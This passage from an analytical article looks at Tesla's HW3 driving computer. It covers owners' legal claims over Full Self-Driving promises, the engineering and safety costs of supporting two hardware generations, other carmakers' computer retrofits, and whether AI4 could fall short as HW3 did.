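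Tesla has argued that failing to reach a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud. It also points out that it told customers to supervise the car, and that buyers did not all see the same statements. The first argument is the most important for HW3, because a company that honestly believed its computer would be good enough is in a different legal position from one that knew it would not be.

Musk's recent statements help both sides. His April 2026 admission supports the owners' claim that the cars lacked the hardware Tesla advertised, and the Miami Herald judged it clear enough to be used as evidence. The fault he described in December may help Tesla explain its 2019 promise, since the company may have believed then that the chip had more than twice its real bandwidth. But Tesla kept installing HW3 until 2023. If its engineers measured the real bandwidth in 2020, the company sold FSD for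 years after it had reason to doubt the hardware. The date Tesla discovered the fault could therefore matter more in court than the fault itself.

In the Netherlands, HW3 owners have organised a collective claim. The Dutch authorities approved supervised FSD in the spring of 2026, about seven years after the first HW3 cars went on sale. Since 2020, Dutch law has let one organisation seek damages on behalf of a group, but the court must first accept it as a suitable representative. Such a claim can take years to reach a decision on the facts. WinFuture expects Musk's remarks about the fault to lead to further lawsuits.

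California's motor vehicle department has also challenged Tesla's marketing, arguing that the names and descriptions Tesla used led buyers to believe that the cars could do more than they could. A win for the department would not give any owner a new computer. A safety recall is also unlikely to provide one, because a computer that is too slow for unsupervised driving may be safe enough with a driver watching.

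### The safety cost of a split fleet

Supporting two generations of onboard computer makes safe software harder to produce, even if nobody sues. Tesla has tried both obvious ways to manage this problem.

In 2024, Tesla's newer AI4 cars still ran software made for the older HW3 computer by emulating it, and Tesla was only then planning its first model specifically for AI4, according to autoevolution. This kept the fleet on one driving model, but the AI4 cars could not make full use of their better cameras and greater processing capacity.

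Tesla then let the older cars fall behind. HW3 cars stayed on version 12.6 for more than a year before getting v14 Lite, while AI4 cars moved through versions 13 and 14. HW3 cars are now behind again because AI4 cars are getting version 15.

The harm from older software depends on how much safer the new version is, and even a modest difference can add up to many crashes across a large fleet. Tesla has not published crash rates for each computer and software version, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose 500,000 HW3 cars each drive 5,000 miles a year on FSD with drivers supervising, or 2.5 billion miles in total. If they have one crash per million miles and would have 0.8 with newer software, the older software accounts for 500 extra crashes a year.

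Old software can also become less suitable as roads change. Cities repaint junctions and introduce new signs, and new kinds of vehicle appear. A model that Tesla no longer trains will not learn to recognise these changes.

Keeping both versions up to date also takes engineers' time. A smaller model can fail in scenes that the larger one handles, so engineers have to test both. If a release needs 400 test scenes in each of 20 categories of rare situation, they have to run 8,000 scenes for one type of computer and 16,000 for two. The three-chip computer in some newer Model Ys may require a third set of tests. Engineers also have to investigate each model's failures separately, and adapting a model to HW3 takes time away from improving the main one.

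If Tesla retrofitted only some of the cars, its fleet would still be split between factory-built AI4 cars, converted cars and unconverted HW3 cars. The converted cars could probably run the same model as the factory-built ones, which would still save a lot of work. But Tesla would have to check that the converted cars' older cables, brakes and steering did not change how they drove.

The difference can also confuse drivers. Someone who rents an AI4 Tesla may learn to trust it at a type of junction that their own HW3 car handles badly. Tesla calls the feature FSD in both cars, and the screens look much the same. Tesla could reduce this risk by telling drivers which situations the Lite version handles less well.

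The gap will become easier to see when the newer cars start to drive unsupervised. Tesla aims to let the first customer-owned Model Ys join its robotaxi fleet in the second quarter of 2027 (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*). A 2024 Model Y with AI4 might then earn its owner money, but a 2022 one could not join.

### Carmakers that have replaced computers

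Volvo has upgraded the computers in cars it had already sold, which Tesla has so far only described doing. In 2025 it gave its EX90 electric SUV a more powerful central computer with two NVIDIA Orin chips, and offered to install it free in existing owners' cars at a service visit.

Volvo's task was much easier. It had been delivering the EX90 for only about a year, so there were few cars to change and they were nearly identical. The cars also kept their cameras. The example shows that replacing a driving computer after sale is practical when the carmaker acts early and the new computer fits the old space and connectors. It is little help in estimating the cost of converting millions of cars that are up to seven years old.

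Chinese carmakers have replaced the computer that runs a car's screens, which is separate from the driving computer. NIO sold owners of its earlier models a faster one, and in 2022 Zeekr, another electric-car brand, replaced it free for owners of its first model. Neither upgrade changed how the car drove. A fault in a screen computer is less dangerous than one in a driving computer, so the carmaker has less to validate.

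Carmakers can make later upgrades cheaper by planning for them. The computer should sit where a technician can reach it without removing the dashboard, with standard connectors and room for a larger successor. Camera cables should be able to carry more data than the first cameras produce, and the cooling loop and power supply should have some spare capacity. This adds a little to the cost of each car, and the carmaker gets the money back only if it eventually replaces the computers.

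### Could AI4 follow HW3?

Tesla says AI4 is enough for unsupervised driving, as it once said of HW3. Musk told shareholders in December that the software on AI4 was about ten times as efficient as at the start of 2025 and had not yet reached the hardware's limits, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). He was 99% confident that unsupervised FSD would be able to run worldwide in 2027, wherever regulators allowed it.

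Electrek is sceptical because it has heard the claim before. It questioned the need for the planned AI4 upgrade and asked whether AI4 could still run the larger models of two to five years from now. But it called AI4 much more capable than HW3, thought the remaining gap might be smaller than HW3's was, and did not predict that AI4 would fail.

Tesla's robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and most of them are Model Ys with AI4. AI4 can therefore support unsupervised driving in at least some places. This is a strong advantage over HW3, which never reached that stage.

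Tesla has promised private owners more than its robotaxis do. A robotaxi operates in an area that Tesla has chosen and tested, staff can help it remotely, and Tesla can suspend the service in bad weather. An owner expects the car to cope with an unfamiliar mountain road at night. Handling more situations may require a larger model, and AI4 has limited room for one, particularly if each chip also has to hold a backup.

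If engineers made the software ten times as efficient in two years, as Musk claims, AI4 could have years of improvement left. But Tesla may have needed that gain because the models it wanted to run were too big for the computer. HW3 proved inadequate even though its software also became more efficient.

AI4 is therefore unlikely to fail as completely as HW3. It is more likely to fall behind gradually, with AI4 cars driving unsupervised in fewer places than newer cars, or only in good weather and at lower speeds. Owners would disagree with Tesla about whether that counts as full self-driving, and the answer would depend on what Tesla told them when they bought the car.

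The AI4 upgrade has reportedly been cancelled, and Tesla has no replacement ready for that situation. When a Cybertruck owner asked about upgrades at the December meeting, Musk talked about possible paths from AI4 to AI5, AI6 or even AI7. He did not say how Tesla would fit the newer computers, what they would cost or when owners could have them.
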